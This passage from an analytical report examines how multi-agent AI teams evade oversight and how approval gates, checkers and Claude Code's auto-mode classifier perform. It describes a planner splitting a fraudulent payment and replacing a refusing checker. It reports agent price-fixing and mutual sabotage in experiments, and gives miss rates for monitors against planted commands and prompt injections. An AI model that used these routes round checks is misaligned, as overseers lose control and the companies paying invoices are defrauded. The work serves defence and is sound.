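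However, no subagent had wider permissions than its session, so attenuation had not failed. An older version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a page for developers, already warned that subagents inherit these modes and can't override them. The software followed this general rule, and the workflow documentation was wrong. Attenuation gives little protection if the permissions at the top are too wide.

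Anthropic has since changed the documentation to state that workflow subagents use the session's permission rules and that Claude Code chooses their mode as it does for other subagents. This matches what PromptArmor observed. A user who starts a workflow in `bypassPermissions` should therefore expect all its subagents to run in that mode too.

### When every agent stays within its grant

A team can do harm even if none of its agents exceeds its grant. Suppose the company requires a director's signature for payments above €10,000, and each payer's grant allows payments up to that amount. The planner splits the fraudulent Hallam invoice for €18,400 into two payments of €9,200 and gives one to each of two payers. Both payers stay within their grants, but the team has paid the full invoice without a director's signature.

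Lending a budget in euros, as L3M does with model calls, wouldn't solve this. It would limit the team's total spending, but a budget large enough for 400 invoices would easily cover both payments.

Information can leak in the same way, even if a team keeps private data and network access in separate agents, as L3M allows. The agent with the private data can send the other agent a question that contains a secret, and that agent can pass the secret on to a website. Eisenach and colleagues calculate that limiting the agents' messages to a fixed total of k bytes would cap the leak at 8k bits, as long as the agents had no other way to communicate. L3M doesn't yet enforce such a limit, and even a limit of 200 bytes would allow 1,600 bits, which is plenty for a password.

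To catch harmful combinations, a harness has to check the plan as well as each agent's permissions. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, propose that a person or a trusted policy service first approve a structured contract for the whole task. The contract specifies the results the task must reach, the states it must never reach, the resources it may use, the duties it must fulfil and the permitted sequences of actions.

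Before an agent adds, replaces or delegates a subgoal, it has to submit evidence that everything the new plan could still do stays within the contract. An explanation in ordinary language gives it no authority. Software outside the planner checks the evidence and allows the change, denies it, or reports that it can't decide, in which case the change doesn't take effect. If the policy or the relevant facts have changed, the agent needs a new authorisation. The software checks each protected action again just before it takes effect.

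Zhu and Wang show with a small example why a list of permitted actions isn't enough. An agent may select an unreviewed piece of software, record a review and direct customers to the software:

safe: select → review → direct customers

unsafe: select → direct customers

All three actions are on the list, and the final action is the same in both cases. A checker needs a record of the earlier steps to distinguish the two cases. Without one, it has to allow both or block both.

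The scheme works well for the first version of the Hallam case, where the planner responded to a refusal by creating an approver with an easier test. Zhu and Wang list replacing a failed goal with an easier one among the attacks they want to stop. If the contract required a phone call before any payment to a new account, the checker would deny the new subgoal, but it would still need a trustworthy record of whether someone had made the call.

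Zhu and Wang tested the method on 96 cases in matched pairs. In the 48 where the plan drifted away from the task, the system never reached a forbidden state, and it completed all 48 harmless counterparts. A simpler checker, which compared past and planned actions with the permitted sequences, missed 11 cases that involved resource limits, outdated information or merging subtasks.

The perfect score is weaker evidence because the researchers defined both the cases and the rules in a small, finite model. Only half of the 48 templates behind the cases correspond to tasks in public benchmarks. The results show that the mechanism can enforce a good contract, but they don't show that an accounts department could write one. The method also covers only one principal and one contract at a time, and it can't control actions that bypass the checked route.

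The contract must also describe the harm in terms that the software can check. A €10,000 limit on each payment would allow both halves of the Hallam payment. The company would need a limit on the total for each invoice or supplier, and somebody would have to think of it before the planner split the payment.

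## Can checkers chosen by the planner be relied on?

Limits on authority cannot stop every bad payment, so many teams also have agents that check other agents' work. How much a second checker helps depends on how the team combines the verdicts and whether the checkers make the same mistakes.

### Two checkers in series or in parallel

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of combining fallible judgments in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if two evaluators approve it in turn. In a polyarchy, either evaluator can approve it alone. The hierarchy lets through fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. Which works better depends on how many of the projects are bad and how serious each kind of mistake is.

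Suppose each checker passes an item with probability p, which is 90% for good work and 20% for bad work. If two checkers judge independently, both pass the item with probability p², and at least one passes it with probability 1 − (1 − p)².

| Arrangement | Good work passed | Bad work passed |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 90% | 20% |
| Two independent checkers, both must agree | 81% | 4% |
| Two independent checkers, either is enough | 99% | 36% |
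| Two checkers with identical judgments | 90% | 20% |

If 8 of the 400 invoices are bad, a single checker lets through 1.6 of them on average and holds up 39 good ones. If two independent checkers must both approve each invoice, they let through 0.3 bad ones and hold up 74 good ones. Leaving aside its own cost, the second checker is worthwhile if a bad payment costs more than about 28 times as much as a needless delay, as an €18,400 fraud clearly does.

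This assumes that a refusal is final. If the planner can replace a checker that refuses, the arrangement is "either is enough", even if the company's policy gives it another name.

In practice, two checkers are rarely fully independent or fully identical. If ρ is the correlation between their verdicts on bad work, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical), both pass a bad item with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p) = 0.04 + 0.16ρ

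A second checker is therefore worth a lot at low values of ρ and nothing at 1.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Shared mistakes make checking less reliable, because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as correct.

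Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, and they measured how this similarity affects judging. Their judges scored free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

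Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges provide about as much information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. However many judges join, this number stays below 1/ρ.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Kohli scored their answers against the majority view of 100 human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Their majority vote matched the best single judge on one dataset and did worse on two others. Some of these models are old now. Kohli also deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so a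 panel would probably do better on clearer questions.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining mistakes overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If verdicts on bad invoices were equally correlated, two checkers would both pass a bad one about 13% of the time, compared with 20% for one checker and 4% for two checkers whose errors were independent.

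*SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, reports the same measure for a panel of 21 judge configurations.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven developers | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
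| Hossain and colleagues, six leading and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The last column measures information, not accuracy. The *SynthAVE* panel was more accurate than any of its members, although it was worth fewer than three independent judges. Conversely, the mixed panel in the bottom row was right 91.5% of the time, less often than GPT, Claude and Grok voting alone (93.3%). A weak judge can be independent of a strong one because it makes many mistakes of its own. But on a second dataset, about harmful answers, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

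The easiest way for a planner to get a second opinion is to write a different prompt for the same model, but this seems to be the least useful kind of variety. Hossain and colleagues found that judges with different prompt styles were as correlated as judges with the same style. In *SynthAVE*, judges from the same model family had an error correlation of 0.53, against 0.34 across families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. However, the planner can't choose a checker from another developer if its company permits models from only one.

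### Models that judge their own work

The best evidence for having a separate subagent do the checking comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026). In the study, models fixed real software bugs and then rated how likely each fix was to be correct. In one condition, the model rated the fix in the conversation where it had written it. In the other, it rated the same fix in a new conversation, where the fix was presented as if the user had supplied it.

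The researchers measured the probability that a model would rate a random working fix above a random broken one. It was 0.99 when the model rated the fix in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so in the turn after writing the fix, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in a single turn. The probability fell mainly because the model rated broken fixes too highly. In another test, models were five times as likely in the original conversation as in a new one to approve code that followed a malicious instruction. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

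Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on its own, so the problem lies in the shared conversation rather than in what the model is told about authorship. A fresh subagent running on the same model avoids this problem, but a fork probably does not, because it inherits the conversation.

A model can still favor its own work when it judges that work in a new conversation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied judges that apply a rubric, a list of criteria that the work either meets or fails. A program could verify each criterion, such as whether code passes a given test, so the right verdicts were known. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass it if GPT-5 had written it than if an unrelated model had. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a few judges showed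 no bias. GPT-5 was still right in 97% of all its verdicts, so a good overall score can hide such errors.

The bias was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they applied a rubric, which is a drawback for the tournament pattern because it relies on such comparisons. If all the attempts come from the judge's own model, the bias favours none of them, but if the planner mixes models, the contest might be unfair.

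In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the difference.

Other researchers have found little such favouritism. In *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark on child safety, leading models did not show a strong tendency to judge their own family leniently. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no significant family preference after controlling for question difficulty and actual answer quality. The bias evidently depends on the model and the task. It also overlaps with the problem of shared mistakes, since a model that misread a specification while writing code may misread it again while checking.

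### Agents that must judge each other

Anthropic's multi-agent experiments of August 2026 show how these similarities affect whole teams. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When the researchers asked each agent in a swarm to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects hit similar failures even though they could talk to each other. In a test with a shared job queue, the agents all tried to get their jobs through by sending constant requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

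Opposed interests did not make the agents check each other either. The researchers had agents compete as sellers, each told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices through the public listings. Anthropic expects agents with different backgrounds and from different developers to behave less uniformly.

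Two further experiments tested whether agents can tell which sources to trust. In the first, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied some of the time. The reports overlapped, so the agent could notice contradictions, but it had no warning that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

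In the second, groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two properties, and then voted for one. The facts known to all four favored the wrong option, while those favoring the right one were known only to individual agents. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of cases, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent given all the facts was almost always right, so the groups failed at sharing and weighing the facts, not at understanding them.

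The same thing could easily happen in an accounts team. Suppose three agents have seen Hallam Paper's invoice, the order and the delivery note, which all match, and a fourth has seen the bank account Hallam used last time, which differs from the one on the invoice. A majority vote would favour payment. The company paying the invoice would do better with a rule that any documented discrepancy stops the payment until someone resolves it.

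Anthropic points out that prompting the agents to be more sceptical wouldn't solve both problems. An agent that doubts every source is harder to deceive but also more likely to dismiss the one colleague who knows something. People deal with this through reputations, courts and peer review, which agents mostly lack.

In the game experiment, the choice of model mattered far more than assigned roles and hierarchies, which had little effect. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, and completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, but largely because their agents avoided each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high completion rate while also doing real work on shared files.

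In the last of these experiments, researchers told three copies of a model, all with equal powers, each to convert the same program into a different language, without telling them about each other. Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and sabotaged the others' work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had won by force. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were unresolved after four hours. The experiment tested a conflict over goals rather than checking, but it suggests that equal powers are a poor basis for a check. If the preparer and the approver can undo each other's actions, a refusal holds only as long as both accept it.

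### Does a hidden planner make checkers worse?

In many products, the subagents don't know that a planner is steering them. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) tested whether this matters in 365 runs, each with five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. Each team had a visible leader, a hidden coordinator or no leader.

Fukui reports that hidden coordination raised a "dissociation index" by almost one standard deviation compared with visible leadership. The index combines the share of private monologue with counts of certain words, though its name suggests a disturbed state of mind. The hidden coordinator's prompt also told it that the members could not directly see its statements, which is an ordinary reason for it to speak less in public.

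In the other half of the experiment, which is more relevant to checking, teams reviewed a software specification with three planted errors: a contradiction, a security flaw and a privacy problem. They found at least one error in all 125 runs, whatever the structure, and each error in at least 98% of runs. The hidden coordinator made no measurable difference, but the task was too easy to reveal one. The scoring was also loose. It searched for keywords and found some in all 60 reviews of a specification with no planted errors.

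All the confirmatory data come from one model. In small pilot rounds with Llama 3.3 70B, the share of runs that found any error was 89%, then 62%, then 11%, so a weaker model might react quite differently. Fukui concludes that hidden orchestration makes such systems unsafe, but this goes well beyond the results, which do not show that a hidden planner makes checkers miss more errors.

### Does central coordination contain errors?

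*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the figures people usually cite for central coordination. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. Teams whose agents worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a central orchestrator amplified them 4.4 times.

The factor estimates, from the text in the execution records, how much extra work coordination failures caused, so it doesn't show that a coordinator removes three quarters of the errors. Measured by the share of tasks that failed, the teams did only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as badly as a single agent. The separate agents also had no checking by design, because the last agent joined their answers together without comparing them. The comparison is therefore better evidence for having some check than for having it at the centre. The effect of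 central coordination also varied widely by task, raising scores by 81% on financial analysis and cutting them by 50% on a planning game.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) contains a theorem that explains when a central hub should help. It assumes that the workers err independently and that the hub catches each error with the same probability d. If each of n workers errs with probability p, and one surviving error spoils the result, the team fails with probability

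1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

If five workers each make an error 10% of the time, independently, and there is no hub (d = 0), the chance that at least one error gets through is 41%. A hub that catches three quarters of the errors reduces that chance to 12%.

The assumptions are reasonable for slips by individual workers. They fail for a mistake in the planner's own instructions, because it reaches every worker at once and the planner has little chance of noticing it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this difference by inserting factual errors into question-answering tasks for six kinds of team, running on three models from the Qwen family. An error in one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. When all the agents that read the shared input received the error, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. The errors were in the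 task material, not in a planner's instructions, but a planner's misunderstanding would spread along the same path.

Planners also seem to make a large share of the mistakes. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, traced failures in four types of multi-agent system and attributed only 32.4% of them to the agents that carried out the subtasks and most of the rest to the orchestrator. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports that errors spread quickly through teams with a hub and more slowly through decentralised ones, but in the fitted model the error eventually reached about 98% of the decentralised team too.

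Central coordination thus filters the workers' errors but amplifies the planner's. The planner can also misjudge its workers. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, found that the name or brand a subagent displays can affect how much a planner trusts it.

### When the planner also writes the rubric

Adversarial verification needs a rubric, and in a team that designs itself, the planner usually writes it. None of the studies above tested a rubric that a planner wrote for its own team, but a simple calculation shows why it matters who writes the rubric.

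Suppose there is a probability q that the rubric leaves out the one question that would expose a bad invoice, and that checkers then pass it. If the question is there, each of k independent checkers passes the invoice with probability 20%, and all of them must agree. The invoice gets through with probability

q + (1 − q) × 0.2ᵏ

With q = 10%, one checker lets it through 28% of the time, two checkers 13.6%, and five checkers 10.03%. Adding more checkers cannot bring the figure below 10%, because they all work from the same incomplete list.

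Appointed checkers have three main advantages over an agent that reviews its own work, and the planner's control of the rubric affects them differently.

The benefit of checking work in a fresh context largely remains when the planner writes the checker's rubric, because the improvement that Khullar and colleagues measured came from moving the work to a new conversation. The planner can spoil this benefit by adding its own argument for why the work is correct. A harness could prevent this by giving the checker only the original documents.

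Checkers are least reliable when they are given a narrow question. Anthropic's engineers recommend one verifier for each rule that an agent tends to miss, plus a sceptical reviewer to limit false alarms. This makes sense because an agent with one rule to check can't overlook it among fifty others. However, Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when judges saw one criterion at a time. The larger problem is that a narrow question leaves the checker little room to notice anything else. In the Hallam case, the second approver approved a fraud even though it answered its narrow question correctly.

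Anthropic's language conflict shows on a small scale how much the choice of criteria can affect an outcome. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the conflict with a performance contest. The agent that wanted Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favor Rust. It won, and the other two gave up their assignments. A planner under pressure to clear a backlog could also choose criteria that favor the result it wants, and it wouldn't need anyone's agreement.

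Executable tests, the third advantage, can be the strongest kind of check because their result doesn't depend on a model's opinion. But a test checks only what somebody designed it to check. An IBAN, the standard format for European account numbers, contains two check digits, so a short program can detect nearly all copying mistakes. The same program would accept the fraudster's account, because its IBAN is also valid.

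| Check on the Hallam invoice | Mistake in copying the account number | Fraudster's account |
|---|---|---|
| An agent confirms that all fields are complete | Misses it | Misses it |
| A second agent rereads the invoice | Usually catches it | Misses it |
| A program tests the IBAN's check digits | Almost always catches it | Misses it |
| A program compares the account with the last one paid | Catches it | Catches it |

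A planner could run the first three checks a hundred times each and still pay the fraudster, because only the last check brings in a fact from outside the invoice. Good evidence given to the right agent can help more than another opinion. Yu and colleagues saw a related benefit in their question-answering teams, where giving retrieved documents to one well-chosen agent raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average while using 16% more tokens.

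Tests can be relied on if someone other than the planner chose them and the planner can't change the data they use. Bun's existing test suite met the first condition. A test that the planner writes during the task may contain the same misunderstanding as the work it checks.

A company can benefit from this by setting only the few rubric questions on which a serious loss depends, such as whether the account has changed, and letting the planner add any others. Anthropic's researchers divided the work similarly in the 45-agent search for security flaws. The agents reviewed each other's findings, but a separate arbiter agent set up by the researchers decided which findings counted.

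The company can also measure its checkers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with known answers to estimate how accurate judges are and which mistakes they share. With a planner that builds a new team for every job, last month's estimate may not apply to today's checkers, so the examples have to go into the job itself. The company could mix ten forged invoices into the 400, without telling the planner, and block their payment at the bank. If the checkers independently pass 20% of forgeries, at least one of the ten will get through with a probability of

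1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

and the company will learn that the checking is weak before it releases the other payments.

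## What changes when approval is decided outside the team?

A planner can replace a checker that refuses, however good the checker is. A company can prevent this by moving approval to a gate, a control outside the acting agents that must approve an action before it takes effect. In the Hallam Paper case, a gate would reduce the planner's reach from {draft, approve, transfer} to {draft, transfer}, so the planner couldn't complete a payment alone, no matter how many approvers it created.

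Companies' existing software doesn't replace an approval check outside the team. *Faramesh* (2026), which proposes a gate for agents, points out that access management controls who may act, but not whether a particular action should run. Logs record a payment only after the bank has made it, and the software that coordinates agents doesn't control what their actions do outside the team.

### A planner, a gate, an executor and an auditor

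In September 2026, Jing tested a gate for agents that run commands and change files on a Windows computer. The design has four roles:

1. The planner drafts an action. It can submit an ordinary command or a structured request, which names an operation from a fixed list and gives full file paths.
2. The policy gate compares the action with a file of 17 rules and answers "allow", "ask" or "deny". "Ask" means that a person has to approve on the spot, and no answer counts as a refusal.
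3. The executor checks the approval again and runs the action.
4. The auditor goes through the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

The agent can't write to the gate, its rules or the log. The gate is an ordinary program without a language model, so an agent can't persuade it to approve a request. Structured requests are easier to check than commands, because the same operation can be written as many different commands and the gate would have to recognise them all.

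### An approval for one exact action

Jing's first version approved the agent's request but didn't check the file that the executor then ran, so an agent could change the file after approval. In a test with a decoy file, two of seven such changes ended with the decoy deleted.

The gate now computes a digest of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte does. The executor recomputes the digest just before running the file and refuses to run it if the two differ. After this fix, none of the seven changes worked. The benchmark also contains 31 attacks on approvals, such as altering approved files or forging approvals, and the executor's check raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

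An approval also has to expire after one use. One version of the system didn't enforce this and blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse approvals. Making each approval valid only once raised this to 100%. In an accounts department, the same rule would protect against accidental duplicate payments. If the agent making a payment stalls just after sending a transfer and Claude Code restarts it, the used approval won't cover a second transfer.

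*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) explains that European payment law has a similar rule. The code that a customer enters to confirm an online payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, the customer must see both, and changing either makes the code invalid.

For actions other than payments, the approval has to cover the full content instead of an amount and payee. *ZeroGate* (2026) gives the example of writing a document to online storage. If the gate checks only the destination, an agent could write a different document there, so any change to the content requires a new approval. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) applies the rule to web forms, where a page could swap the recipient after a person clicks "approve". Its remedy is to compare the outgoing request with the approved recipient and amount at the moment of sending. An Internet-Draft, *EP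 Authorization Receipts* (2026), proposes a common format that ties each approval to one exact action, but it is not a standard.

Many developers' tools don't work this way yet. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten frameworks for running agents, not including Claude Code or Codex. They could test eight approval mechanisms to see whether the approved action was the one that ran. Three passed, one passed in part, and four let another party change the action after approval. In five of the mechanisms, an approval worked twice if someone restored an earlier saved state of the run. They could test seven of the frameworks for a limit on how many approval requests an agent could make in one run, and none had one.

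Tying an approval to the exact draft does not prevent a bad decision. In the Hallam case, the draft named the fraudster's account from the start and nobody altered it, so the digest would match.

### What the 313 cases measured

Jing's benchmark has 313 cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to get around the rules, the 31 attacks on approvals, and 32 cases with a deliberate fault, such as a missing rule file. Jing ran them on eight variants of the system, from no protection to the full design. The table shows five of these variants. Its middle column covers 117 of the 122 attempts to get around the rules, because the other five could never have run.

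| Variant | Attempts to get around the rules that succeeded | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles, executor checks the file's digest | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, plus a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

It is hard to say how much of the fall from 98.3% to 7.7% comes from separating the roles. The simple text gate stopped 64 attempts. The next step stopped 15 more, but it changed several things at once, including the accepted kinds of request and the handling of errors. The sandbox, which enforces the gate's decisions, stopped 27 of the remaining 36. No variant tests whether a separate auditor or planner stops any attempts.

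The 7.7% also covers only one group of cases. The full design still let through 23% of dangerous operations by Jing's "false allow" measure, which appears to cover the 74 open cases. Jing counts every "ask" as an approval, on the pessimistic assumption that the agent answers its own question, so a person on duty might have stopped some of these operations. When Jing deliberately broke parts of the system, the system refused to act in 87.5% of cases, which is too low for a control that should refuse whenever it fails.

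The sandbox refused six of the 54 normal tasks after the gate had approved them, because the gate allowed work in a temporary folder and the sandbox didn't. The first count was 11, or 20.4%, but five of those were wrongly included because Jing's model of the sandbox had misclassified reading as writing.

The sandbox results in the table come from this model, not from running every case. When Jing ran 94 of the attempts against the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result. Five of those 66 (7.6%) had an effect, which is close to the model's 7.7%, but they were not the five cases the model had predicted. A direct comparison is better evidence that the sandbox works. Of 88 attempts, 45 ran without the sandbox and failed with it, and none failed without it and ran with it.

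Jing is the only author, fixed the benchmark before evaluating any version, and ran everything on one computer. Two other limits matter more for a team that designs itself. The planner in this study drafts actions but doesn't create agents, and Jing leaves out collusion among agents. The results therefore support putting a gate between an agent and the computer, but they don't show how the gate would perform against a planner that splits an action among several subagents.

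Jing found four faults in the software, all by running attacks rather than reviewing the design. One fault made the gate refuse every request of two kinds, so the totals made the gate look strict. A company that builds a gate should therefore test it by actually running actions where they can do no damage.

### Telling the model to ask first

Telling models to ask for approval takes less work than building a gate. Jing instructed Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to get explicit approval before any dangerous action, then ran each model on 150 cases five times. Together, the models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations and 94.7% of the attempts to get around the rules.

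These figures overstate how often the models ignored the instruction, because they also count a request for confirmation as permission, even though a model that asked was following the prompt. GPT-6 Astra, which permitted every dangerous operation by this measure, asked for confirmation in about a third of all its calls. With a reliable person to answer, the instruction would have worked better than 78.1% suggests. Counting these requests as permission is reasonable for an unattended team, where the planner might answer them itself.

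The models were also inconsistent. At the setting that should make answers most repeatable, they gave the same decision all five times in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. But they were less disruptive than the gate, holding up at most one of 30 normal tasks after a majority vote over the five runs. This comparison is only approximate because the gate and models were tested on different samples.

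### Log entries that disappear

The auditor depends on a complete log. When Jing ran the cases one at a time, the log contained every decision, execution and result. When several programs wrote to it at once, some entries were lost without an error message. The loss was 9.66% with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. A Claude Code workflow can run up to 16 agents at a time, so it could easily have more writers than this test did.

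Making the programs take turns reduced the loss to zero, but each entry took about 4.5 times as long to write. Separately, the software silently skipped damaged lines when it read the log, so Jing recommends a check that counts them.

The gate also slows as the log grows, because it has to look up earlier approvals. Jing expects the log to reach 50,000 lines after a month or two of a few hundred decisions a day. At that size, finding a new approval took 164 milliseconds. Searching from the end of the log cut this to under one millisecond, but finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds.

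### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

In auto mode, the approval gate is itself a language model that Anthropic calls the classifier. Anthropic's current documentation lists auto mode as the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

Claude Code first checks an action against the user's own rules, which can allow it, forbid it or require a prompt. Claude can then usually read files, and edit files in the working folder, without review. Edits to Claude Code's own configuration are an exception, so a planner needs the classifier's approval to write itself a new role in the project's `.claude` folder. Most other actions also go to the classifier, including shell commands, network requests and the creation of subagents. When it enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any rule that lets Claude start subagents without review.

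According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, the classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to judge a dangerous action safe, or the results of tool calls, which might contain a prompt injection. A separate check scans those results before they reach the agent.

The classifier has two stages. The first quickly allows or flags each action and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage examines it more closely and can overrule the first. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage cut the share of actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted the added risk to have far fewer interruptions.

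For subagents, the classifier steps in three times:

1. Before a subagent starts, the classifier reviews its task and can block it.
2. While the subagent works, each of its actions goes through the same steps as in the main conversation.
3. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews what it did before the planner reads the report. It can add a warning, but the report still arrives, and any harmful action that it missed earlier has already happened.

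A problem specific to teams is that the planner's instruction takes the place of the user's message inside a subagent. If a planner writes "pay this invoice to the new account", the instruction appears to the subagent's classifier to come from the user. Anthropic therefore carries out the first review before the subagent receives the task, while it is still clear that the task came from the planner.

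Workflows have an additional safeguard. When a script passes a prompt to `agent()`, Claude Code marks the prompt as text that the script computed, and Anthropic says the classifier doesn't treat it as a request from the user. Claude writes the script, so without this safeguard the classifier could mistake Claude's own instruction for the user's permission.

The classifier also reviews messages that Claude sends to other agents before Claude Code delivers them. It allows ordinary messages between agents that work together in one session, so the review is mainly a chance to stop one agent from passing a dangerous job to another.

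Some of the default rules apply separation of duties to software. The classifier blocks Claude from approving its own pull request (a proposed code change), merging one that no human has approved, or disabling the automatic tests that run on each change. It also blocks Claude from removing tests that protect security and from starting other agents that run with neither human approval nor a sandbox. Claude shouldn't be able to get around the first rule by creating a subagent to review its pull request, since all the agents in such a team are Claude, but the classifier has to recognise when this is happening.

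Users can add limits in conversation. If someone writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployment until the user lifts the limit, even if Claude treats the condition as met. But the limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

### How often auto mode is wrong

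The published error rates range from zero to 81%, mainly because the tests ask very different things of the classifier.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026: 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff | | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, March 2026: 52 real actions that went beyond the request | 17% | |
| Anthropic, March 2026: 1,000 artificial data leaks | 5.7% | |
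| Ji and colleagues, April 2026: 253 actions in ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | |
| The 160 of those actions that the classifier reviewed | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Anthropic, August 2026: 1,053 planted commands | 11% | |
| Apollo Research, August 2026: artificial attacks, after improvements | 7% | |

The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR", which doesn't clearly permit overwriting its history.

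Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Their 128 prompts made the user's aim clear, but not the target or the acceptable risk. More than a third of the actions were edits inside the project, which the classifier doesn't review. Anthropic exempts these edits because developers can inspect and undo them with version control. A company that keeps its payment batches as files in the project folder would need another check on changes to those files. The study tested an early version, and Anthropic has since changed both the classifier's model and its rules, so the 81% figure is probably too high for today's product. But a planner's instructions to its subagents are often ambiguous in the same way, so this test is at least as relevant to teams as the others.

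The August figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so catching 89% of them is less impressive than it sounds. Apollo Research, a British safety company, shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, then tested the improved classifier on others Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%.

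Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injections, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the recent Claude models gave in to only 0.09% of attempts even with no safeguards switched on, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance and provides very little evidence about the gate. Willison (2026), a programmer who has long written about prompt injection, wants more independent confirmation.

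### Fixed rules or a model's judgment

| | Fixed rules | A model's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only what somebody has written a rule for | Unfamiliar actions too, but with many misses when the user's wishes are unclear |
| Consistency | The same answer to the same action every time | The answer can change from one run to the next |
| Cost | No tokens, and usually milliseconds | Extra tokens and a delay before the action |

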